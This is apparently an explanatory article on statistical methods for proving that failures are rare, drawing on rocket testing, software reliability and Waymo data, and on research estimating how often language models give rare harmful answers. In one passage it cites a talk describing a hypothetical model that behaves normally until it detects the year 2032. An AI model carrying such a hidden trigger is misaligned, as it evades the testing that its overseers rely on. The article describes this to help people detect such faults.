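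A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it often rejects good designs, and the chance of doing so is called producer risk. To have a 90% chance of passing 1,705 runs without a failure, a vehicle can fail no more than about once in 16,000 flights, which is 1/22 of the rate the requirement allows. Using more runs and allowing more failures reduces producer risk. According to Hanson and Beard, when the limit is 0.27%, a test of 2,000 runs that allows two failures has about a 75% chance of rejecting a vehicle with a failure rate of 0.20%. That chance falls to about 25% with 20,000 runs and 44 failures allowed, and to almost zero with 200,000 runs and 509 failures allowed.

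The assistant's developer faces the same choice. An assistant that causes five severe failures a month, half the permitted number, would fail the 230-million-prompt test 68% of the time. It would fail a test that allowed ten failures only 16% of the time, but that test would need 1.54 billion prompts.

A developer whose model fails will probably adjust it and try again, which increases the consumer risk. If the adjustments achieve nothing and the model stays exactly at the limit, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five fresh tests. Readers of a safety report should therefore want to know how many earlier versions failed the same test.

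### Reading a limit off 2,000 runs

Sometimes engineers need a number instead of a pass-or-fail result, such as the acceleration that 99.865% of flights will stay below. The obvious method is to run 2,000 simulations, sort the results from lowest to highest, and take the 99.865th percentile, which lies between the 1,997th and 1,998th values.

This is too optimistic. The 1,997th value has a 71% chance of being below the true percentile, and the 1,998th has a 49% chance, so a structure designed to withstand the value in between would probably be too weak. The second-highest of the 2,000 results falls short 25% of the time. The highest falls short 6.7% of the time, slightly under the 10% that the requirement permits. Hanson and Beard therefore recommend a value three quarters of the way from the second-highest result to the highest.

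This method comes from order statistics. It works for any continuous distribution because each run has a 0.135% chance of landing above the true percentile, whatever the shape of the curve, and the number of runs above it follows the binomial formula. For the same reason, the method doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. A developer who wanted to know the grader score that only 1 answer in 100 million exceeds would still need to generate 230 million answers and take the highest score.

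If engineers know the shape of the distribution, they can often use fewer runs, because a measured value contains more information than a pass or a failure. Johnson and White (2012), in *Probabilistic Requirements (Partial) Verification Methods Best Practices Improvement*, tested sampling plans based on measured values for NASA. These plans generally gave similar protection to pass/fail plans with smaller samples, but needed much larger samples for some very skewed distributions. Nobody knows the shape of the distribution of an AI model's worst answers, and a curve fitted to ordinary answers may be badly wrong about the rare ones.

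The FAA considers 500 to 1,000 simulated flights usually adequate, even though 1,000 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is below 0.23%. It uses these runs to describe the spread of normal flights, including how position and velocity vary together at each moment. If the errors are normally distributed, 1,000 runs determine a standard deviation to within about 2%. The casualty risk is then calculated using separate estimates of failures, debris and population, so the simulations don't need to include any casualties. An AI developer who only counts dangerous answers has no such chain of calculations, so the failures themselves have to appear in the sample.

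### The case against proving extreme reliability by testing

Aviation engineers debated this decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of at most 1 in a billion during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

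One could instead find and fix faults and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini explain these diminishing returns in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it achieves less. After 40 failures in one military command system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The paper also cites data from large systems in which about a third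 of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Other evidence could fill the gap, such as the developer's record with similar products. If n earlier products all met the requirement, and an observer had no opinion beforehand, the chance that the next one will meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Four safe models in a row would therefore justify about 83% confidence in the fifth. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. The 83% figure also assumes that someone has established the first four were safe.

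How much of this applies to an AI assistant depends on its allowed failure rate. Butler and Finelli's flight computer handles ten inputs a second, so it may fail only about 3 times in 10¹⁵ inputs. The assistant's allowed failure rate per input is 3.6 million times higher. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process test inputs quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time is 1.3 years. A developer can run thousands of copies of an assistant at once, so testing 230 million answers is feasible.

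But a stricter limit puts the assistant in the same position as the aircraft. Suppose the developer wants to show that an answer capable of killing thousands of people will occur less than once in ten years. At 12 billion answers a year, this would take 276 billion answers without such a failure, or 23 years of normal use. In general, showing that a failure happens less than once in a given period takes 2.3 such periods without one.

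### The grader sets a floor

Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They argued that the main doubts would then be about other things, such as whether the test equipment and the method of judging the results can be completely trusted. They also objected to colleagues who said they had set a fixed limit on what testing can prove, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

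Grading is probably the tightest constraint on testing the assistant. A doctor who checked one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,900 years to check 230 million answers. A program therefore has to grade most of them, and it will miss some failures and flag some acceptable answers.

False alarms are the easier kind of error to handle. At one per million harmless answers, the test will produce about 230, which a doctor can review in four hours. Subtracting the expected number instead of reviewing them would not work, because the number of false alarms varies by about 15 either way by chance, and an assistant whose failure rate is at the limit would produce only 2.3 real failures.

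Missed failures are harder, because nobody sees them. If the grader catches a share s of dangerous answers, a test with no confirmed failures gives

P ≤ 2.3 / (s · N)

With a grader that catches 60% of failures, the developer needs 384 million answers instead of 230 million. That modest increase would be enough if the 60% applied to every kind of failure. But if the grader misreads the unusual abbreviation for micrograms in the same way as the assistant, it will approve every dangerous dose that results. For those answers s is zero, so no number of runs will expose them.

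If doctors checked 10,000 of the answers the grader approved and found nothing wrong, missed failures could still be as common as 2.3 in 10,000, which is 23,000 times the limit. To show directly that missed failures are rare enough, the doctors would have to check about 230 million approved answers, which is the 1,900 years of work the grader was meant to avoid. Testing the grader on known dangerous answers takes much less time. If it caught all 100 of them, s would be at least 97.7% with 90% confidence, but only for failures like those 100.

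Doubt about the test also limits how much confidence more runs can provide. A developer who thinks there is a 5% chance that the grader has a serious blind spot can't be 99% sure of the result, even after a trillion answers.

### What a quiet month says about the next one

Releasing the model gives the developer a much larger sample. The prompts come from real users and the tools are real. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what a period without failures justifies. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

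t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without strong evidence of another kind, a system that has run for a year without failure has a 50% chance of running for another. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first observe a billion. For example, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will last a million must essentially believe, before the test begins, that it will last that long.

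The formula works equally well with prompts instead of hours. After 230 million answers without a severe failure, there is only a 19% chance that the next billion will contain none, and about a 10% chance that they will contain more than the permitted ten.

Companies often release a product to a small group before expanding. Suppose the assistant's developer starts with 1% of users, who send 10 million prompts in the first month, and finds no severe failures. The developer can then be 90% confident that the rate of severe failures is below 2.3 per 10 million prompts. If it expands tenfold, the second month could bring an average of up to 23 severe failures. If it only doubles the number of users, the figure is 4.6. Expanding slowly limits how many people a bad model can harm before anyone notices.

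It does less to prove that the model is good. If usage doubled every month, the total would pass 230 million prompts during the fifth month. By then the developer may well have replaced the model, since OpenAI's GPT-5 releases were only a few months apart. The first users may also be unusual. If they are mostly programmers, five months without a known failure will be little evidence of how well the model answers parents with a sick child. The grader still has to find the failures, because most users who receive a wrong dose won't know it is wrong.

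When a severe failure occurs, the developer will change the model, and the change might introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make a system worse by any amount. The only way they see to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure. For safety-critical purposes, a cautious developer would restart the count of runs after every significant update.

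### Self-driving cars as a test case

In the United States, 1.09 people died in traffic for every 100 million miles driven in 2013, a rate per mile very close to the assistant's limit per prompt. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

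Estimating the rate takes more runs than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years at the human rate. They concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test driving alone. For the assistant, the same precision would take 9.6 billion prompts if it failed at exactly its limit.

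Ten years later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has almost reached that distance, with 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. But it was already selling rides during much of this driving, so most of the evidence that Kalra and Paddock wanted before release came after it. At the more than 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update, 275 million miles take about 16 months.

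The evidence is strong for serious injuries. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction, which implies about three such crashes instead of 58. With three events, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is 7.8. At that limit, Waymo's rate would be about 13% of the human rate, provided the comparison is fair. Independent researchers also found a large difference, though for crashes in general. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million Waymo miles.

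For deaths alone, the distance is still too short to settle the question. Human drivers would be expected to be involved in only about three deaths over 271 million miles. The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death raises it to about 435 million. A fair comparison would also have to count every death regardless of fault, as the human death rate does. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes one that would have to be included, from an accident in Dallas in August in which a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

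Waymo has an advantage over the assistant's developer because a serious crash is hard to miss, and US regulators require companies to report it. The assistant handles as many prompts in eight or nine days as Waymo has driven miles in its whole history, but its dangerous answers are harder to detect than crashes.

Despite Waymo's good average, California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026 as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Six days earlier, three of them had driven into a construction zone on a closed section of freeway. Another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. Its human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the favourable comparison on city streets could not have settled whether the cars were safe on freeways.

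Similar incidents had led to a restriction in May. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but according to the regulator, its cars continued to enter construction zones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from its past miles. Some of the 271 million miles were driven by versions no longer in use, and they count as evidence about today's cars only to the extent that updates have not made the cars worse.

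## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

A test of N runs with no failures can't show that the failure rate is much below 2.3/N, so a developer who can't do enough runs has to estimate the rate of failures that never appeared. Rocket engineers sometimes have the same problem. Hanson and Beard consider a requirement that allows about one failure in a million when there is time for only 2,000 simulated flights, all of them well inside the limit. They suggest fitting a curve to the results and finding the point where it reaches a probability of one in a million.

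The estimate depends on which curve the engineer chooses, and Hanson and Beard warn that this uncertainty is difficult to control. Data that aren't normally distributed sometimes pass statistical tests for normality. If the data clearly aren't normal, it may be better to fit a curve to only the most extreme 10%.

Even then, the choice of curve matters enormously. Suppose a structure breaks at a load of 200. In 2,000 simulated flights, the load exceeds 100 in 10% of flights and 120 in 1%. Three standard curves pass through both of those points:

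| Curve | Load exceeded once in 1,000 flights | Chance of exceeding 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 135 | 4 in 100 billion |
| Exponential tail | 140 | 1 in a million |
| Power law | 144 | 16 in a million |

Only about two of the 2,000 flights should exceed the loads in the middle column, too few to distinguish a load of 135 from one of 144. Yet the chance of breaking is about 400,000 times higher under the power law than under the normal curve.

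Fitting a curve also requires a measured quantity, which a grader's yes or no doesn't provide. The per-prompt failure probability does.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

If a prompt produces a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who samples one answer will almost certainly see nothing wrong. Sampling thousands of answers would show that this prompt is much riskier than one that fails once in a billion attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such differences in risk between prompts to forecast failures among far more prompts than were tested.

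They start by estimating the failure probability p of every prompt in the test and converting it to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so extending a straight line through the scores can never give a probability above 100%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is about 1% at the tenth-highest score and 0.1% at the highest. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

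ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Among n prompts, the riskiest should have a score near the level that a share 1/n of all prompts exceed. Setting S = 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

and reversing the transformation turns this score back into a probability:

p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n)))

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three families of curves. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level falls exponentially as that level rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues choose this family partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. That is a reasonable guess, but the theory also allows the other two families.

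For an invented example, suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest fails once in 1,000 answers, or 10⁻³, and the tenth-riskiest once in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. To keep the arithmetic simple, draw the line through these two prompts alone. Going from the top 1% of prompts to the top 0.1% changed the exponent from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its previous size. A straight line in ψ means that every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by three quarters again:

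| Number of prompts | Exponent | Failure probability of the riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 0.53 | 29% |

The same curve can forecast the total number of failures. If it held for the invented assistant, the riskiest 0.1% of its prompts would cause about 3,000 severe failures a month, 300 times the limit. A test that sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have found no severe failures.

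The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the measurements. If the tenth-riskiest prompt had failed once in 3,200 answers instead of once in 10,000, the forecast for the riskiest of a billion prompts would fall from 29% to about 6%.

Measuring these probabilities by counting also takes a lot of work. To see about ten failures from a prompt that fails once in 10,000 answers, a tester needs 100,000 answers. Doing this for 1,000 prompts would take 100 million answers, still almost half of the 230 million needed to test the assistant's limit directly. A tester could save some of this work by stopping early on prompts that are clearly not among the riskiest.

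### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by measuring something narrower. They had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each prompt, they calculated the probability that the model being tested would answer with one particular harmful sentence. This takes a single calculation because the model computes the probability of every word fragment, but it leaves out the many other ways to phrase the same harmful answer.

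They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error, taken on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. In the easier task of forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

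Jones and colleagues also fitted a normal curve to all the scores instead of a straight line to the top ten. The normal curve's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. The two methods differed much more in forecasting how often prompts would exceed a level of risk that no test prompt had reached. The straight line was wrong by a factor of about 6 or 7 on average, and the normal curve by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000. Adding test prompts made the normal curve's forecasts worse, probably because most of them were ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the riskiest ones.

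They also tried the method on complete answers, sampling 100 to 500 for each of 10,000 prompts. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt failed more than half the time but some later prompt did, the forecast correctly put the highest failure rate above 50% three times out of four. This is encouraging, but these failures were far more common than the ones the assistant's developer worries about.

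The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to billions of prompts, since on a logarithmic plot this means extending the line only a little further. However, their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and the error grew as they looked further ahead. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but nobody has checked whether the forecasts would still be too high over a longer range.

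The method also assumes that test and real prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast with the latest prompts during release to estimate how much longer a model can stay in use at low risk.

Even with a perfect sample, the method can miss a whole kind of failure. For example, the assistant might always misread an abbreviation for micrograms that appears in one prompt in 10 million. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from other prompts. Those scores may lie on an almost perfect line that forecasts one severe failure a month, when the true number would be 101 because the abbreviation causes another 100. Repeating the test with 1,000 fresh prompts would give nearly the same line, so the forecast would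 look reliable.

### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Let M(y) be the probability that the model gives the answer y to a fixed prompt, and let h(y) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability is

p = Σ M(y) · h(y)

Now take an altered copy of the model that gives the same answer with probability A(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by A(y) changes nothing:

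p = Σ A(y) · [M(y) / A(y)] · h(y)

This is an average over answers from the altered copy, so the tester can estimate it by drawing N answers from that copy:

p ≈ (1/N) · Σ wᵢ · h(yᵢ), where wᵢ = M(yᵢ) / A(yᵢ)

The weight w corrects for how much more often the altered copy gives an answer than the original does. The estimate is right on average as long as the copy can produce every failure that the original can.

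Suppose a parent asks about a dose, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An altered copy does so 20% of the time. Out of 500 answers from the copy, about 100 are dangerous. If the alteration made every dangerous answer 2,000 times as likely, each has a weight of 1/2,000, and the estimate is

100 × (1/2,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000

The standard error is about 9%. To get the same precision by sampling from the original model, the tester would need 1.25 million answers. A sample of 500 would probably contain no failures.

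Real weights vary much more. The weight of an answer is the product of the ratios for all its fragments, so small differences build up. If the original model gave each of 300 fragments a probability 1% higher than the copy did, the weight would be about 20. An altered copy therefore has to produce more failures while otherwise staying as close as possible to the original.

### Dangerous answers from apparently safe models

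Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single answer can hide. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick the models into answering. For each request, they recorded the answer built from the most probable fragments, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer:

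| Model | From the single answer | At least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed the ranking. Qwen2.5-7B initially answered more of the requests than Llama-3.1-8B, but after 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed.

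Some of these harmful answers may be grading errors. With 10,000 answers per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests. But if false alarms are equally common for every model, they can account for at most 17.9% of the requests, based on the Olmo results, so most of the increase for the two Llama models and Qwen is probably real.

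Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to estimate the failure probability for each request. They used a tenth of the requests to search for the altered copy that gave the steadiest estimates, and used that copy for all the requests. Estimates from 500 to 1,000 answers from this copy generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers, including for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. That is 10 to 20 times fewer answers, though the figure mainly reflects the sample sizes they chose to compare.

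The comparison is weakest for the rarest failures. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one failure on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no failures. Agreement near 1 in 10,000 can therefore show only that the estimates are roughly the right size.

The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a developer has but most outsiders don't. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason in writing before answering.

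### Harmless rewording

Small changes to a prompt's wording can have large effects, whereas a small change in the wind usually moves a landing point only slightly. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The meaning stayed largely the same, but the estimated failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a 300-million-fold increase.

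No feasible amount of ordinary sampling could confirm the figure of 5 in a trillion, and it may be much too low. The higher probabilities are easier to check. For 100 of the requests, Angell and colleagues sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the rewordings. The figures were 5% and 31% for Phi-4, and 17% and 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

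A developer therefore can't take one wording of a question about children's medicines and assume that the result applies to all the others.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to forecast the risk from new prompts. If F(τ) is the share of tested prompts whose failure probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts will exceed τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For example, if 1% of tested prompts exceed τ, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast results for the other 70%, and the forecasts were close.

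This test was fairly easy because the researchers split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request had wordings in both groups. The "new" prompts were mostly new ways of asking questions they had already tested. This formula also uses only the observed shares and doesn't extrapolate beyond them. If no tested prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the forecast risk is zero, however many prompts are still to come. Angell and colleagues note that their estimates could be used in Jones and colleagues' extrapolation, which would reduce the work of measuring each prompt.

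### A precise estimate that misses most failures

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate without any sign of error. Suppose the assistant can fail on the parent's question in two ways. It misplaces a decimal point in 1 of every 100,000 answers and confuses milligrams with millilitres in 9 of every 100,000, so the total failure rate is still 1 in 10,000. The altered copy misplaces the decimal point in 20% of its answers but confuses the units in only one in a million.

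About 100 of the 500 altered answers have a misplaced decimal point, and each of those answers has a weight of 1/20,000. The estimate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value. The weights are identical, and the standard error again appears to be about 9%.

Only one test in 2,000 would include an answer that confuses the units. That answer would have a weight of 90 and would raise the estimate to about 18%, which is 1,800 times too high. The method is still right on average because one such overestimate makes up for about 2,000 underestimates, but a developer will probably run the test only once.

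Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that shows where the error comes from. If r is the share of altered answers that fail, the variance of the estimate, relative to the square of the true probability, is

(1 − r + d) / (r · N)

Here d measures how unevenly the alteration raises the probabilities of different failures. It is zero if all the failures become more likely by the same factor. In the example with two kinds of failure, d is about 162,000, and the true standard error is 40 times the probability being estimated. But a tester who calculates d from the 100 failures in the sample will get zero.

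Averaging the weights of all the answers, including harmless ones, is a partial check, since the average should be close to 1. Here the missing failures would lower it by only 0.00009, far too little to notice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell from the weights in a sample whether the altered copy misses other ways to fail.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by training the altered copy in small steps. Each step makes the event more likely, while a penalty keeps the copy's probabilities close to the original's. The penalty increases if the weights become too uneven.

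At first the copy almost never produces the failure, so training needs a substitute goal that gives useful feedback sooner. Suppose the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data. Training could reward delete commands. This goal is too broad, because many of those commands would fail for lack of permission, but it would only waste some samples. A goal that is too narrow is more dangerous. If training rewarded only one of several delete commands, the copy might rarely use the others, and the estimate would miss most of the failures they cause.

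The events in the experiments were much simpler than this. In the main experiment, the model continued a text by 10 to 50 fragments, and the event was that a chosen fragment appeared somewhere in the continuation. Some of these events had a probability of 1 in a billion. Yang and colleagues could still check the estimates, because the model computes a probability for the chosen fragment at every step, even when it outputs another. Adding up these probabilities until the fragment first appears, then averaging over many continuations, gives the probability of the event. For the rarest events, this calculation was accurate to about 1%.

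The trick is a good way to test importance sampling, but it works only because the event is the appearance of a particular fragment of text. It would not work for dangerous answers about a child's medicine, because no single fragment makes such an answer dangerous.

Yang and colleagues measured efficiency by counting how many continuations each method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. For events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, and continuations of 50 fragments, their method needed about 1,100, while ordinary sampling needed 92 million. With the training of the copy included, their method was still about 950 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the gain stayed above 800-fold at every level of accuracy they plotted for these events.

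The gains were smaller when the event required three chosen fragments. The best gain, including training, was 35-fold when the fragments had to appear in a fixed order. When any order counted, it was 11-fold, probably because the copy had to cover more ways for the event to happen. For common events, training used far more computing than it saved. For one three-fragment event with a probability of 0.7%, the method took nearly 150 times as much computing as ordinary sampling.

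Yang and colleagues also tried an alternative by Dorman and colleagues, which makes random changes to existing texts and tends to keep those that bring the event closer. It used 38% more computing but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

These results make estimates near the assistant's limit seem possible, but Yang and colleagues tested only two small models. GPT-2 Small has about 120 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the version of Gemma-2 they used has 2.6 billion. Errors were generally larger for Gemma-2. They also trained a separate copy of the model for each event and kept the prompt fixed. A developer can't train a separate copy for each of a billion prompts, and nobody has shown that one copy would work for all of them at such low probabilities.

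The standard of accuracy is also loose for a safety limit. If an estimate of 1 in 100 million could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from one to 100 severe failures a month. To allow for this error, the developer would need an estimate below 1 in a billion.

### Rare prompts

The assistant fails every time it gets a prompt containing the misread abbreviation, so the difficulty is finding such a prompt. Importance sampling can address this by changing the distribution of prompts instead of the model. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) was the starting point for this work. Wu and Hilton used models with one, two or four layers, while large models have dozens. They estimated how often a model's most probable next fragment would be a chosen target when the text was drawn at random from a formally defined distribution.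 The true probabilities were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000.

One form of importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the target output, then weights each by how likely it was in the original distribution. The tester must therefore know each input's probability, which is possible for a formally defined distribution but not for real prompts.

Wu and Hilton also tried to extrapolate from activations, the numbers that a network computes while processing an input. One of their methods splits each input's activations into a part that measures how strongly they favour the target and a part that contains everything else. Combining parts from different inputs turns 10,000 recorded inputs into 100 million artificial combinations, some of which may reach the target even if no real input did. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but it did badly when the inputs it needed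 were hard to find.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied both weaknesses. For the rarest targets, importance sampling often found no suitable input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Combining activations avoids zeros, but it assumes the two parts are independent, which they may not be, and it tended to overestimate the probability of rare events.

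Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 sets of activations and keeps the 100 closest to producing the target. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, changes the copies slightly at random without letting them fall back below the level already reached, and again keeps the closest 100. If it takes nine rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is

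0.1⁹ = 1 in a billion

This took about 9,000 sets of activations, plus the work of changing them, instead of billions of inputs. But the survivors may all descend from a few early ones. If a different kind of input also leads to the target but looks unpromising in the first round, the tester may discard it and never learn that it mattered. The changes also follow an approximate model of the activations, so some results may not correspond to any text a person could type.

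Which method did best depended on how the comparison treated underestimates. With roughly equal penalties for errors in both directions, the new method beat combining activations on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates cost more, combining activations could win because its estimates were usually too high. One standard penalty, for a true probability t and an estimate u, is

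t/u − ln(t/u) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton avoided the infinite penalty by adjusting the estimates with a formula, but they fitted it to the true values, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu instead changed the penalty so that it is large but finite for an estimate of zero.

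A developer deciding whether to release a model should probably prefer the method that overestimates. Estimating five severe failures a month when the true rate is two may waste some work, but an estimate of zero could lead the developer to release a model that fails a hundred times a month.

### Estimating from the inside of the network

None of the sampling methods can count a failure unless a sample triggers it. In his talk *Low probability estimation* (2025), Hilton described a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Today's prompts contain almost no evidence that it is 2032, so neither replaying them nor extrapolating from the riskiest would reveal the problem. Hilton argued that studying the network's internals is more promising than studying only its answers, even though importance sampling had done better in his experiments with Wu.

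Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems from pursuing harmful aims. In 2025, ARC narrowed its focus to what *ARC progress update* (Eric, 2025) calls "outperforming random sampling" at understanding what a network will do. ARC wants to calculate an estimate from the network's structure and learned numbers, much as an engineer can calculate the strength of a beam without breaking a thousand of them. If this worked for a large model, it could reveal the fault with the abbreviation without using any prompt that contained the abbreviation.

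Matching random sampling in this way has so far been very difficult even for tiny networks. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. ARC wrote that doing so for most of the larger ones would be a major research breakthrough. One of these larger models has 432 parameters. GPT-2 Small, the smaller of the two models that Yang and colleagues tested, has about 280,000 times as many.

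## Where the assumption of known, independent noise fails

Most of the calculations so far treat test runs as independent draws from a known distribution. Rocket engineers assume the same about many of their inputs, but they can often measure how wrong the assumption is and correct for it. An AI developer can correct for some violations of the assumption by sampling differently, but others, such as users who deliberately look for failures, have no counterpart in a rocket landing.

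### What independence buys

Suppose a flight has ten sources of error, each with a standard deviation of one unit. If they are independent, errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and the total spread is √10, or 3.2 units. If they always move together, nothing cancels and the spread is 10 units. In between, if every pair of sources has a correlation of ρ, the spread of n sources is

σ(total) = √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

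Suppose an engineer assumes independence and sets the permitted limit at three sigma, which is 9.5 units. If the errors are normally distributed, the true share of flights beyond that limit depends on the correlation:

| Correlation between each pair | Total spread | Flights beyond 9.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 20% |
| 1 | 10 | 34% |

A correlation of only 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a small set of test data, makes misses eleven times as common.

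Hanson and Beard use a root sum of squares to calculate how much a quantity such as a launch vehicle's maximum acceleration will vary. They multiply each input's standard deviation by the change in output per unit of that input, then take the square root of the sum of the squared products. They state that this method assumes independent effects, and note that engineers can extend it to correlated inputs.

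Rockets have plenty of those. Warm weather makes a solid motor burn faster and also thins the air. An error in the propellant's mass shifts the vehicle's centre of gravity. Where such correlations are significant, the FAA recommends drawing the inputs jointly. To do this for two normally distributed inputs, the software draws two independent random numbers, z₁ and z₂. It uses z₁ for the first input and

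ρ · z₁ + √(1 − ρ²) · z₂

for the second. With a correlation of 0.8, a first input two sigma above its mean will on average come with a second input 1.6 sigma above. Engineers can do this because physics suggests which inputs vary together and test data show by how much.

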